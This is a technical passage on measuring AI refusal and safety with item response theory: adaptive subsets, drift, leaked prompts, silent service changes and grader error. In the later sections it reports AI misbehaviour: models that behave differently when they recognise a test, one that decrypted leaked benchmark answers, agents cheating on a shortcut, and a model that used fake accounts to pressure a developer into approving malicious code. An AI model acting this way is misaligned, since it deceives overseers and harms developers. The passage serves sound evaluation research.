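Their adaptive method starts with θ = 0 and picks the prompt with the most Fisher information at that value. After each response, it re-estimates θ and picks the next prompt the same way. To test the method, they set aside ten models, fitted the item parameters on the rest, and compared the ten models' ranking on a few prompts with their ranking by plain score on the full benchmark. They repeated this with 70 to 100 random splits. The table shows how many prompts the method needed for a rank correlation of 0.90, and how well the same number of randomly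 chosen prompts did.

| Benchmark | Models | Prompts | Prompts needed | Saving | Correlation with random prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 82 | 5,694 | 6 | 99.9% | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 77 | 1,000 | 51 | 95% | 0.78 |
| HarmBench | 77 | 400 | 17 | 96% | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 29 | 11,435 | not reached with 3,000 | none | 0.97 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 77 | 100 | 20 | 80% | 0.75 |
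| WMDP (biology) | 29 | 1,273 | 78 | 94% | 0.86 |

In their conference abstract, Spagliardi and colleagues give a slightly smaller saving for AIR-Bench, 99.7%. Using the same subset for every model saved nearly as much, 80% to 99.8% on the benchmarks where IRT helped. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues got similar results on several benchmarks, where about ten adaptively chosen prompts produced rankings that correlated with the full ranking at 0.92 to 0.94.

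On HarmBench, though, random prompts did just as well, and on SafetyBench they did better, reaching 0.90 with about 556 prompts. A correlation of 0.90 is also a weak standard for comparing successive releases, which tend to rank close together. If the short test swapped first place with second, third with fourth, and so on through all ten models, the correlation would still be 0.94. The method would save a lot of money on a rough survey of the field, but a company that wants to know whether its new model beats the last one needs far more than six prompts.

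The claim about resolution rests mainly on the Anthropic Red Team prompts. On these, 67 of the 77 models responded safely more than 95% of the time, but their θ values ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Spagliardi and colleagues give the example of two models with similar scores, 0.957 and 0.999, whose θ values differ by nearly five units. On 1,000 prompts, those scores would mean 43 failures and 1 failure, respectively.

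The plain scores are enough to show that the model with 43 failures is worse than the model with 1, since the gap is over six standard errors. IRT adds an estimate of the distance between them, nearly five units, but this is very uncertain because it depends on the second model's single failure. A 95% interval for that model's true failure rate runs from about 0.003% to 0.56%. If all the prompts were equally difficult and had a = 1, the two models could be anywhere from about 2 to 7.5 logits apart.

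The prior also has a large effect. Spagliardi and colleagues assumed that θ follows a standard normal distribution, on which a value of 6 is extremely improbable. With this prior, the estimate satisfies

θ = Σ aⱼ(xⱼ − Pⱼ),

where xⱼ is 1 for a safe response and 0 for an unsafe one. The right-hand side is the number of passes beyond what the fitted model predicts, weighted by discrimination. For θ to be 6.06, this surplus has to be 6.06. If every a were 1, the fit would be predicting about seven failures for a model that had one. Without the prior, θ would rise to about 8. A model with no failures at all would score about 6.2 with the prior and infinity without it. The discriminations in the real fit vary, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show that 6.06 is a compromise between one failure and an assumption. The prior hardly matters for the model with 43 failures.

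For models between these extremes, the ranking often depends on a handful of prompts. A model that scores above 0.95 has between 0 and 49 failures, so the 67 models in this range have only 50 possible scores and some must tie. θ separates tied models by the discriminations of the prompts they failed. This could improve the ranking, but the fit has to estimate those discriminations from 77 models that rarely failed any prompt.

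Spagliardi and colleagues give a formula for the standard error of θ but no values for individual models. Their other checks can't settle the matter either. The fit reproduces each prompt's pass rate with a typical error of at most 4 percentage points, but that error was measured on the same responses used to fit it. The savings test treats the plain score as the right answer, so it can't show that θ is better than the plain score. A more direct check would split the 1,000 prompts into two halves, estimate θ separately on each, and see whether the 67 models come out in the same order.

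### Floors

Scores near 0% lose information in the same way. If one release passes 1% of a very hard set and the next passes 2%, the difference in θ is about 0.7 logits, the same as between 98% and 99%, and just as hard to detect. On an over-refusal set, the models that score near 0% are the strictest. The hard part of OR-Bench consists of harmless prompts that several large models had refused, so models with similar refusal habits are bound to do badly on it, and a modest reduction in their caution might barely change the score.

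A prompt has no finite difficulty if every model passes it or every model fails it. Spagliardi and colleagues discarded prompts whose variance across models was 0.01 or less before choosing their subsets. With 77 models, a single differing result raises the variance to 0.013, so the rule removed exactly the prompts on which all models had the same result.

Dropping prompts that every model passes or every model fails is sensible for ranking the current models, but it could be a mistake in a series of evaluations that will run for years. A later model might be strict enough to pass a prompt that every current model fails, or lax enough to fail one that they all pass. To catch either change, an evaluator should keep running these prompts but leave them out of the fit.

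Prompts with scores near 0% should also be read, because they may not belong in the test. In the Do-Not-Answer data, five of the six models gave a response labelled harmful when asked to explain sexual fetishes in detail. GPT-4's answer reads like an encyclopedia entry and adds that fetishes are not inherently harmful. An IRT fit would give this prompt a very high difficulty, but the low score is more likely due to most people seeing nothing wrong with answering it.

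### Hard sets built from old failures

When a test saturates, one way to make a harder one is to keep the prompts that the current model failed. This selects prompts partly by difficulty and partly by chance, because models usually generate text with some randomness and may fail a prompt on one run but pass it on the next.

Suppose a company tests a model that fails each of 1,000 prompts 10% of the time. In one run the model fails about 100 of them, and the company makes these its new hard set. The model's score on this set is 0% by construction. If the company runs the same model again, it will respond safely to about 90 of the 100. A successor that behaves identically will also score about 90%, and if the company compares that with the original 0%, it will wrongly report a large improvement.

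Real prompts differ in difficulty, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. Suppose instead that the model always fails 50 of the prompts and fails each of the other 950 only 5% of the time. The hard set will contain about 98 prompts, nearly half of them included by chance. If the same model were rerun on that set, it would score about 46%.

Fixing this takes only one more run of the old model on the chosen prompts. The company discards the responses it used to select the prompts and compares the new model with the fresh run. In both examples, an unchanged successor would then show no gain, apart from ordinary sampling error.

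A second bias comes from consistent failures, and a fresh run doesn't fix it. Suppose two equally strict models each always fail 50 of the 1,000 prompts, with no failures in common. A hard set built from the old model's failures gives the old model 0% and the new one 100% on every run. A company can avoid this by choosing prompts that a separate group of models found hard, or by drawing equally on the failures of both models. This matters for sets such as OpenAI's Production Benchmarks, which the company built around cases that its existing models handled poorly.

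### Sampling each prompt many times

Many evaluations record one response per prompt, often with the randomness switched off so that the model always picks the most probable next token. Longjohn, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, point out that this method can't distinguish a prompt the model refuses 60% of the time from one it refuses 99% of the time. They instead sample many responses to each prompt, with the randomness that users would get.

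Each prompt's refusal probability is given a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, which favours values near 0 and 1. After r refusals in n responses, the posterior is Beta(0.5 + r, 0.5 + n − r). The evaluator can then estimate how many prompts the model refuses reliably, for example more than 95% of the time.

GPT-4o mini refused 98 of 100 harmful prompts from the JailbreakBench benchmark in a single run with randomness switched off. With 50 sampled responses per prompt, the most probable number of prompts it refused more than 95% of the time was 94. The single run therefore made the model look somewhat more reliable than it was. For at least one prompt, the model almost never refused.

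Ten responses are too few for this purpose. If a model refuses a prompt ten times out of ten, the formula gives a 70% chance that its true refusal rate is above 95%, compared with 98% after 50 refusals out of 50. The 70% figure also depends heavily on the prior. A uniform prior, which treats all refusal rates as equally likely beforehand, would give 43%.

Longjohn and colleagues also tried collecting each new response for the prompt where it would most reduce the remaining uncertainty. This made little difference on JailbreakBench but helped when they compared the quality of two models' answers.

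Repeated sampling can compensate for easy prompts. Collecting 25 responses instead of one to each of 100 prompts at P = 0.99 reduces the standard error from 1.0 to 0.2 logits, and gives about as much Fisher information as one response to each of 100 prompts at P = 0.5. But the extra responses provide no information about requests outside those 100. If the aim is a better average, 2,500 different prompts would be just as precise and would cover more requests. Repeats are more useful when good prompts are scarce, or when evaluators care which requests a persistent user could get the model to answer.

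Repeated responses to each prompt also make it safer to build a hard set from past failures. In the example with 1,000 prompts that each fail 10% of the time, the company could keep only those that the old model failed in at least 10 of 20 responses. It would almost certainly find none, and would correctly conclude that the model didn't consistently fail on any of the 1,000 prompts.

### Writing prompts at a model's boundary

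An evaluator can write prompts that the model passes about half the time, where Fisher information is greatest, instead of collecting more responses to easy prompts. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026) call this Dynamic Boundary Evaluation in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, and apply it to four kinds of behaviour, including refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

They first built a bank of prompts for each behaviour. For harmful requests, they generated 500 candidates by randomly combining plain requests from a set of 875 with up to three of 397 known jailbreak techniques, such as role-play. Nine open-weight models from four families then each responded to every candidate 40 times, giving about 180,000 responses.

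They kept a prompt only if at least one of the nine models passed it between 20% and 80% of the time. A filter on the average pass rate would have been less effective, because the average can look reasonable even when no model is near its boundary. For example, if eight models always pass a prompt and the ninth always fails it, the average is 89%. The filter left 293 harmful prompts and 299 harmless ones. They then fitted a Rasch model to each set, with the average θ of the nine models set to zero.

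The scales hardly depended on any one of the nine models. Wang and colleagues removed the models one at a time and refitted the scales. The order of the prompts barely changed, with rank correlations of at least 0.978, and the removed model's θ moved by at most 0.034 logits on the two refusal scales. Individual prompts moved more, typically by about 0.1 logits, which was 2.5 to 3.6 times what chance alone would produce.

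If a new model falls outside the range of the original nine, a search program writes new prompts for it. The program tries a request with some combination of techniques, estimates the model's pass rate p, and scores the attempt as 1 − 2|p − 0.5|, which is highest when p is 50%. It then favours requests and techniques that have scored well. The nine original models also answer the new prompts, which puts the prompts' difficulties on the existing scale.

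The search mostly worked in a test on the nine original models. The Rasch model predicted average pass rates between 47% and 63% on the harmful prompts written for seven of them, and 71% and 83% on those written for the other two. Wang and colleagues treat these two as cases that the Rasch model fits badly.

Five models from other families, not used to build the scales, provided a harder test. Three were stricter on harmful requests than any of the original nine, whose θ ranged from −0.76 to 1.05. One of the three, Falcon-H1R-7B, also refused more harmless requests than any of the nine. The table shows estimates of θ before and after Wang and colleagues added about 50 prompts at each model's boundary, either to the whole bank or to the subset chosen by an adaptive test.

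| Model and behaviour | Whole bank | Whole bank plus new prompts | Adaptive test | Adaptive test plus new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-H1R-7B, refusing harmful requests | 3.60 | 3.28 | 4.91 | 3.12 |
| phi-4, refusing harmful requests | 2.19 | 2.26 | 2.76 | 2.80 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, refusing harmful requests | 1.78 | 1.79 | 2.11 | 2.01 |
| Falcon-H1R-7B, answering harmless requests | −2.20 | −2.22 | −1.81 | −2.34 |

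The new prompts brought two very different estimates of Falcon's strictness much closer together, but they did not do the same for phi-4, whose two final estimates are 0.54 logits apart. The standard errors of the phi-4 estimates are only 0.026 and 0.048, but they leave out much of the real uncertainty because they were calculated as if the prompts' difficulties were known. A gain of half a logit between two releases would be hard to trust on this evidence.

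One problem is that the method moves the floor effect to the nine original models. A prompt at Falcon's boundary has a difficulty of about 3.3. Under the Rasch model, the strictest of the nine would pass it about 10% of the time and an average one about 4%. The prompt is informative about Falcon, but the models used to estimate its difficulty nearly always fail it. Strict models would have to be added to the original group as they are released, and leading commercial models, which the group doesn't include, might be further out of range than Falcon was.

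To compare two releases, a company could generate prompts at each model's boundary and run both models afresh on the combined set, which would guard against favouring either one. Most of the harmful prompts would still be requests that use jailbreak techniques. Two models that both refuse nearly every plain request might therefore score very differently on this set. The difference would show how well they resist those techniques, and users who ask plainly might never notice it.

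## Whether prompts keep their difficulty across generations

If half of last year's models refused a prompt and nearly all of this year's do, the models may have become stricter overall, or this prompt alone may have become easier for them to refuse. Psychometricians call the second case item parameter drift, a change over time in an item's difficulty or discrimination for models with the same trait level. It is a form of differential item functioning (DIF), in which an item is harder for one group of models than for another at the same trait level. Here the groups are older and newer models.

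Four causes can produce a change that looks like drift, but not all of them are drift.

| Cause | What changes | Is it item parameter drift? |
|---|---|---|
| Developers train on the prompt | New models pass it more often than their strictness elsewhere would predict | Yes |
| A company rewrites its policy | A different response becomes correct | No. The rule is part of the item, so this is a new item |
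| Models recognise the prompt as a test | Behaviour in tests differs from behaviour in use | Yes, if models recognise only some prompts. If they recognise all of them, θ measures strictness during tests |
| A company alters the service behind a model's name | The system that responds | No. The test-taker has changed |

Dropping the affected prompts repairs a link between two tests only if the cause is drift. If a company has instead changed its policy or service, the prompts are fine, and the evaluator has to re-examine what the scores describe.

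### Prompts in training data

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists four ways test items can enter training data. Web scrapers copy the benchmark's files, or blog posts and teaching materials that discuss the items. Fine-tuning sets include similar questions, and some developers deliberately add test items to raise their scores. Paraphrases and translations can have the same effect as exact copies, so removing only exact copies is not enough.

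There is strong evidence of contamination in capability tests. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) cites a study that found contamination of up to 91.8% on popular benchmarks, affecting nearly all major models. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that answers to a web search test leaked through academic papers, blog posts and code repositories. In some cases, the model recognised the test and decrypted its answers.

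For refusals, the evidence of leaks is only indirect. HarmBench and XSTest have been public for years, so developers could have trained on them, but there seems to be no comparable audit tracing refusal prompts into a model's training data. Leaks may also matter less for refusals, because a leaked exam question often comes with its answer, while a harmful request on a web page usually appears without a refusal. A model pretrained on that page may learn little about how to respond. The risk is greater in fine-tuning, where developers pair requests with the responses they want.

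Training on a published prompt can also make a model safer by teaching it to refuse all similar requests. The model's strictness has then risen, and the prompt is still a fair test. The prompt's difficulty drifts when the model learns to refuse only that prompt and its close variants. For example, a model with θ = 1 has a 73% chance of passing a Rasch item with b = 0. If training raises that chance to 95% without changing how the model responds to other requests, the item's difficulty for that model has fallen from 0 to about −2.

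### Rewritten policies

Suppose a company starts allowing its model to explain in general terms how a poison works, and 60 of its 1,000 test prompts ask for this. A model that gives such explanations fails all 60 prompts under the old rule and passes them under the new one. Its score rises by 6 percentage points, although its responses haven't changed.

A changed grading rule is easier to correct for than leaked prompts if the company has saved the old responses, because it can grade them again under the new rule. The revised scores show how well each release follows today's policy. They don't fairly judge the old model's training, since its developers were aiming at a different policy, but they let the company compare both releases on the same items. If only the old scores survive, the company should leave those 60 prompts out of the link.

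### Recognising the test

Anthropic audits its models in simulated scenarios and examines their internal activity for signs that they recognise the scenario as a test. A judge model then scores each transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more means that this recognition seems to have shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) compares the share of transcripts that scored 6 or more: 32% for Claude Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2.

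These figures come from another model's judgement of audit transcripts, so they don't show how many ordinary refusal prompts the models would recognise. cheema also objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changes behaviour, or in which direction.

Research on harmful requests suggests that test awareness can make models either more or less compliant. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, reports that the model cooperated more with misuse when Anthropic suppressed its internal representations of test awareness. Recognising a test would therefore make this model look safer than it is, although even with the awareness suppressed, it misbehaved less often than two earlier Claude models. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* raises the opposite possibility that models comply more readily with harmful prompts when real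 consequences seem absent. Another abstract of the same study, *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?*, reports that steering open-weight models towards or away from test awareness significantly changed their safety behaviour, with effects that differed between models.

Awareness of being tested may also matter less than what a model thinks the test is for. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions during long tasks in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling the models that they were in a test made no significant difference, but telling them the correct objective and telling them an incorrect one moved their scores substantially in opposite directions. Jonnalagadda (2026), in *Verbalized vs Behavioral Eval-Awareness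 in Frontier and Frontier-Adjacent Reasoning Models*, cites a related finding that adding or removing remarks about being tested in a model's written reasoning had limited effect on what open-weight models did.

The effect would cancel out of a comparison if it were the same for every release, but peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found a case where it differed. The task had a tempting shortcut, and some prompts included an added line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The logits in this table are calculated from the published cheating rates.

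| Prompt | Fable 5.1 cheated | Fable 5.2 cheated | Apparent gain in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the line | 57% | 34% | 0.9 |
| With the line | 53% | 7% | 2.7 |

The newer model looks better either way, but the gain is nearly three times as large when the prompt's text identifies it as a test. peralice calls the result very tentative, and it concerns one line in one task about cheating. Still, an anchor prompt that newer models recognise as a test and older ones don't could distort a trend in refusals in the same way. No fixed correction would work, because the size and direction of the effect depend on the model.

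### Changes behind a model's name

The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio has measured how much a service can change while its name stays the same. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes its benchmark of 542 prompts, which 15 specialists with doctorates wrote by hand. The prompts fall into three tiers. The top tier has 249 prompts on the most dangerous topics, which models should refuse for ordinary users. Another 149 concern dual-use research, which models should discuss only with verified scientists. Models should answer the remaining 144, which are harmless, though some come close to the boundary.

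Marshall and colleagues ran every prompt ten times on each of 52 models. On 2 July 2026, a few weeks after the first run, they reran four of the models with the same prompts and grading. SecureBio has since begun regular reruns, and its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports two more changes.

| Model | Period | Harmful or dual-use prompts refused | Harmless prompts answered |
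|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | May to July | 45.5% to 73.5% | Changed by 2 points or less |
| GPT-5.5 | May to July | 67.2% to 52.3% | Changed by 2 points or less |
| Grok 4.20 | May to July | 80.2% to 68.0% | Changed by 2 points or less |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May to July | 94.9% to 95.0% | Changed by 2 points or less |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 29 October to 5 November | About 99% throughout | 37.3% to 56.7% |
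| Grok 4.7 | Early October to early November | 88.5% to about 80% | Rose slightly, from about 97% |

With ten runs per prompt, chance would rarely change the refusal rates in the first four rows by more than about 2 points. Three of the observed changes in those rows are far larger, and as large as many differences that companies report between releases.

A hosted service may screen requests or responses with a separate classifier and return a block instead of an answer. BioTIER counts these blocks as refusals. Gemini's refusals were all ordinary responses in the first run, but by July almost all were blocks. SecureBio infers that Google had added or tightened a filter, and it also traces the changes in Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 to blocks. For Opus 5.5, this fits Anthropic's statement, published days later, that it had continued to reduce false positives from its safety classifiers.

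Companies differ in how much they rely on moderation filters separate from the model. The biology software company LatchBio found that nearly all of Grok 4.6's refusals in its tests came from the model itself, while those of the other models it analysed came mostly from separate moderation. A pass rate doesn't show this difference, so evaluators should also report the share of prompts blocked by filters.

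Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) states that the two products are the same underlying model, with stronger cybersecurity and biology safeguards on Fable. Their refusal rates on biology prompts could therefore differ widely, and the difference would not be evidence of what training had changed.

Unannounced changes to a service also make hosted models poor anchors. If a tester had used Gemini 3.1 Pro as the only common model between a May test and a July test with new prompts, the link would have depended on Gemini's θ staying the same, but its refusal rate rose by 1.2 logits. The tester would conclude that the new prompts were 1.2 logits easier than they are, and would place every other model in the July test 1.2 logits too low. With Grok 4.20 as the anchor, the error would be about 0.6 logits in the opposite direction.

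The shifts of the four rerun models (+1.2, −0.6, −0.6 and 0) happen to nearly cancel, so using all four works well on average. But the shifts vary so much that the linking error would be about 0.4 logits. Repeating the test soon after the first run wouldn't guarantee stability either, since Opus 5.5 changed within a week.

### An audit of open models

An open-weight model's files don't change, so an evaluator can rule out silent updates. Scores can still change a lot from one release to the next. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) found this in *The Moving Target*, an audit of three successive releases from each of four open model families. Every model answered the same 200 items from each of five tests of truthfulness, fairness and safety, with three prompt templates.

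Scores changed by an average of 8.0 percentage points between adjacent releases, ignoring direction. Fan and colleagues simulated the changes that chance would produce if the true pass rates had stayed constant, and those averaged 2.2 points. Of the 40 actual changes, 19 were declines. The table shows the scores on their version of XSTest.

| Family | First release | Second release | Third release |
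|---|---|---|---|
| Yi | 51.6% | 65.2% | 74.7% |
| Qwen | 74.2% | 65.5% | 63.7% |
| Mistral | 73.5% | 70.2% | 70.6% |
| Gemma | 64.2% | 77.8% | 77.0% |

Fan and colleagues note that leaked prompts should raise scores, so the many declines count against leaks as the main explanation. But they did not check for contamination, and a leak could have hidden part of a larger decline. The audit gives good reason to retest each release instead of reusing an old score, but it can't show whether the models changed or the difficulties of individual prompts did.

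Fan and colleagues state most of the study's other limits themselves. The models had at most 12 billion parameters, ran in a compressed form and could generate only 64 tokens. Some releases were also larger than their predecessors, although the average change was still 7.7 points when size stayed constant. Four of the five tests were modified versions. The XSTest version used a yes-or-no question about refusal and took the correct answer from the type of prompt, so it did not directly test whether a model refuses. Most importantly for drift, Fan and colleagues kept only the total for each test and not the responses to individual items, so nobody can check whether a few prompts caused most of a change.

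### Finding anchors that have drifted

An evaluator can use those responses to calibrate the anchors separately on older and newer models, link the two scales, and compare each anchor's old and new difficulties on the same scale. An anchor that has become much easier for the newer models, relative to the other anchors, has probably drifted.

The comparison depends on how many anchors have drifted. Suppose a test has 20 anchors, and some have become 2 logits easier for newer models because developers trained on them. The scales have the same unit, and the evaluator links them by the anchors' average difficulty.

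| Anchors that drifted | False gain in θ | How the drifted anchors look after linking | How the stable anchors look after linking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 logits | 1.5 logits easier | 0.5 logits harder |
| 10 | 1.0 logits | 1.0 logits easier | 1.0 logits harder |
| 15 | 1.5 logits | 0.5 logits easier | 1.5 logits harder |
| 20 | 2.0 logits | Unchanged | None left |

With five drifted anchors, the evaluator can identify them as outliers, remove them and link again, which eliminates the false gain. With 15 drifted anchors, the five stable ones look like outliers, and removing them would increase the false gain from 1.5 to 2.0 logits. The method therefore works only if most anchors are stable, and the evaluator needs some other reason to believe that they are.

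Detecting drift in a single prompt also takes many models. The usual test divides the shift in the prompt's difficulty by √(SE_old² + SE_new²), where each SE is the standard error of the difficulty estimate in one calibration. With one response from each of n models, this standard error is roughly 2/√n for a Rasch item that models pass about half the time. With 20 older and 20 newer models, only a shift of more than about 1.2 logits would be statistically significant. If the models pass the prompt 95% of the time, the shift would have to exceed about 2.8 logits. Leaked prompts tend to have high pass rates like this, which makes their drift especially hard to detect.

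Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, measured how many test items change difficulty when translated. They used a mathematics test in 11 languages and a general knowledge test in seven, with about 100 models on each, and fitted a separate Rasch model for each language. They chose as anchors the quarter of the items whose difficulty ranking varied least across languages. They used these anchors to put each language on the English scale, then tested whether each remaining item was easier or harder than in English.

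| Test | Items with significant DIF, on average | Range across languages | Average shift in difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MGSM) | 48.3% | 34–63% | 1.14 logits |
| General knowledge (Global MMLU) | 31.8% | 21–69% | 1.50 logits |

Testing hundreds of items would normally produce many false alarms, so Dhar and colleagues used a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among flagged items to 5%. Across both tests, the average shift changed the chance of a correct answer by about 22 percentage points for a model at the item's difficulty level. A general difference between languages can't explain the shifts, because the anchors had already removed it.

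These percentages don't predict how many refusal prompts will drift between releases, because translation changes a prompt's wording and reuse doesn't, and because all the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters. But the study shows that an overall link can hide large shifts in individual items. If 20 refusal anchors shifted independently in random directions by an average of 1.14 logits, as on the mathematics test, the linking error would be about 0.3 logits.

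Anchors can also favour one company's models. Marshall and colleagues found that Anthropic's models were more likely than others to refuse conceptual questions about biology as well as practical ones. They did not test for DIF, but the pattern suggests conceptual prompts are easier to pass for Anthropic's models than for equally strict models from other companies. If the newer half of a calibration included more Anthropic models than the older half, this difference between companies could look like drift over time.

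### When every anchor moves together

The last row of the invented example, in which all 20 anchors drift equally, is the central problem for anyone who wants to equate refusal tests. Suppose developers train on an entire public benchmark and every anchor becomes one logit easier for the new models, which are no stricter about anything else. In the two-parameter model, the log-odds of a safe response become

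a(θ − (b − 1)) = a((θ + 1) − b).

The left side describes a model with the same strictness facing easier prompts, and the right side describes a stricter model facing the same prompts. Both give the same probability for every response, so no amount of data on these anchors can distinguish them, and neither a test of model fit nor a DIF test will detect a problem. Equating holds the anchors' difficulties constant, so the result is one logit of added safety.

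The same ambiguity arises when models recognize that they are being tested. A UK AI Security Institute evaluation found that newer Claude models behaved better than Claude Mythos 5, which had used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the Institute disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. More runs of the same scenarios would measure the improvement more precisely but would not settle the disagreement.

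### Evidence from outside the anchors

One solution is to write more prompts than the test needs and keep a random subset private from the start. Suppose the public prompts become 1.5 logits easier between two generations, relative to a fixed scale, while the private ones become 0.5 logits easier. The 1-logit difference is drift caused by publication, and at most 0.5 logits is a real gain in strictness. Marshall and colleagues kept a hold-out set for BioTIER for this purpose. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), another biology benchmark, goes further by publishing only one pair of example evaluations and restricting access to the full set of 107.

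*LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* warns that even restricted benchmarks can enter training data indirectly, for example when developers train one model on another's outputs. Testing a hosted model also sends the prompts to its developer's servers. A private hold-out set is therefore most trustworthy the first time an evaluator uses it. Keeping the prompts secret also makes it harder for outsiders to check their quality.

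Rotating the anchors limits how long each prompt is exposed. An evaluator might retire a third of them each year and calibrate replacements alongside the remaining ones. Comparisons across years then depend on a chain of links, each with its own error. If every link has an independent linking error of 0.13 logits, the error after five links is √5 × 0.13, or about 0.29. Drift in a consistent direction accumulates faster, so a false gain of 0.1 logits per link becomes 0.5 after five. Rotation can slow drift, but it can't correct drift that has already entered the scale through the older anchors.

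An evaluator can also avoid the old prompts by calibrating new ones on archived open-weight models, like those in Costa's proposed panel, and then giving them to the newest models. Developers cannot have trained the newest models on prompts written after that training ended. If the estimated gain is 1.5 logits on the old anchors but 0.5 on the new prompts, the old anchors have probably drifted by about one logit.

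This is probably the best of the three remedies for leaked prompts, but it requires the new prompts to be equally difficult for archived and current models of the same strictness. New prompts may reflect recent attacks that only current models have learned to resist, which would exaggerate the gain. The archive also has to include strict models, because without them it would provide little information about the hardest new prompts, as with the nine original models in Wang and colleagues' study.

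None of these remedies stops a model from recognising a test, since a new private prompt can still look like a test. Cam (2026), in *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, proposes filtering information about specific evaluations out of pretraining data, but the argument is mainly conceptual, and Cam wants more experiments first. Hsu and Arnesen's approach of comparing test behaviour with real use is more direct, and OpenAI has begun tracking the gap between the two. If a new release refuses more harmful requests in tests than its predecessor but no more of the comparable requests in ordinary traffic, test recognition becomes a serious possibility. Outside testers can't make this comparison without access to that traffic.

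## How much of a change comes from the grader

Switching graders can change a model's score even when its responses stay the same. Using the same grader for every model can still distort a comparison if the grader makes more mistakes on one model's responses than on another's.

### Four kinds of grader

The oldest automatic method is string matching, which counts a response as unsafe unless it contains a listed refusal phrase. A classifier, like the one Mazeika and colleagues made for HarmBench, learns from responses that people have labelled. A prompted language model judges the response according to instructions. An expert rubric, as in FORTRESS, describes what would count as a harmful response to each prompt, and a person or language model checks the response against it.

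All four can usually recognise a flat refusal, but they treat other responses differently:

| Grader | Partial compliance | Harmful content with a warning | Safe but helpful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| String match | Unsafe, however little the response gives away | Safe if the warning contains a listed phrase | Unsafe, because it contains no refusal |
| Trained classifier | Depends on where the people who labelled its training data drew the line | May pass if the style is unlike the training data | May fail if it resembles harmful answers on the same topic |
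| Prompted language model | Varies between graders, even with the same instructions | An opening apology can tip the verdict towards safe | May fail if the grader reacts to the topic |
| Expert rubric | Consistent, if the rubric says how much detail is too much | Unsafe, if the rubric covers only the content | Safe, unless the rubric is too broad |

Human graders also need a rule for partial compliance. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes a five-level scale on which level 2 is an indirect refusal and level 3 gives some relevant information with significant caveats. Responses at level 3 or above count as harmful, but if the cut-off were one level higher, every level 3 response would count as safe.

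StrongREJECT (Souly et al., 2024) was an early attempt to separate useful harmful answers from responses that comply but give no real help. A refusal scores zero, and the grader rates any other response from 1 to 5 for specificity (s) and for convincingness (c). The score is then (s + c − 2)/8, so ratings of 4 and 3 give 0.63. Newer graders break the task down further. JADES, for example, splits a harmful request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each.

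### The error formula

A grader's sensitivity is the share of unsafe responses that it labels unsafe. Its false-alarm rate is the share of safe responses that it labels unsafe. Together they determine the reported rate:

reported unsafe rate = sensitivity × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate).

Suppose a model responds unsafely to 1% of requests, and the grader catches 80% of those responses but also wrongly flags 0.5% of the safe ones. The reported rate of unsafe responses is then 0.8 × 1% + 0.005 × 99%, or about 1.3%. If a new grader also catches 80% but wrongly flags 1.5% of safe responses, the reported rate for the same model is about 2.3%, roughly three quarters higher.

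The table compares this with the effect of raising sensitivity instead.

| True unsafe rate | Reported by the old grader | Reported if false alarms rise to 1.5% | Reported if sensitivity rises to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 1.4% |
| 10% | 8.5% | 9.4% | 9.5% |
| 50% | 40.3% | 40.8% | 45.3% |

The grader's false alarms affect scores most when almost every response is safe. With a false-alarm rate of 1.5%, a perfect model would average only 98.5%. Missed failures matter most on hard test sets.

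False alarms also accumulate when a request counts as failed if the grader flags any of several responses. With 50 responses per request and an independent 1.5% chance of a false alarm on each, the grader would flag 53% of requests to a model that never responds unsafely. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports an example with Best-of-N, an attack that makes many attempts and keeps the one a grader rates most harmful. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of the attacks tested, but the lowest after a correction for false alarms.

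### Recovering the true rate

The formula can be rearranged to give the true rate:

true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate).

For the new grader in the example, the corrected rate is (2.3 − 1.5)/(80 − 1.5), which gives back 1%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces the correction to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. Evaluators don't know the two error rates, so *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating them from a calibration set, a sample of responses that people have also labelled.

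When the reported unsafe rate is near zero, the estimates of the grader's sensitivity and false-alarm rate have to be extremely precise. Suppose the reported rate is 2%, sensitivity is 80%, and the grader wrongly flags five of 500 responses that people judged safe. The estimated false-alarm rate is then 1%, with a 95% interval from about 0.3% to 2.3%. The corrected unsafe rate is 1.3%, but it would be 2.1% if the false-alarm rate were 0.3%, and −0.4% if it were 2.3%. A negative rate is impossible, so the evaluator can say only that the true rate is probably between zero and about 2%.

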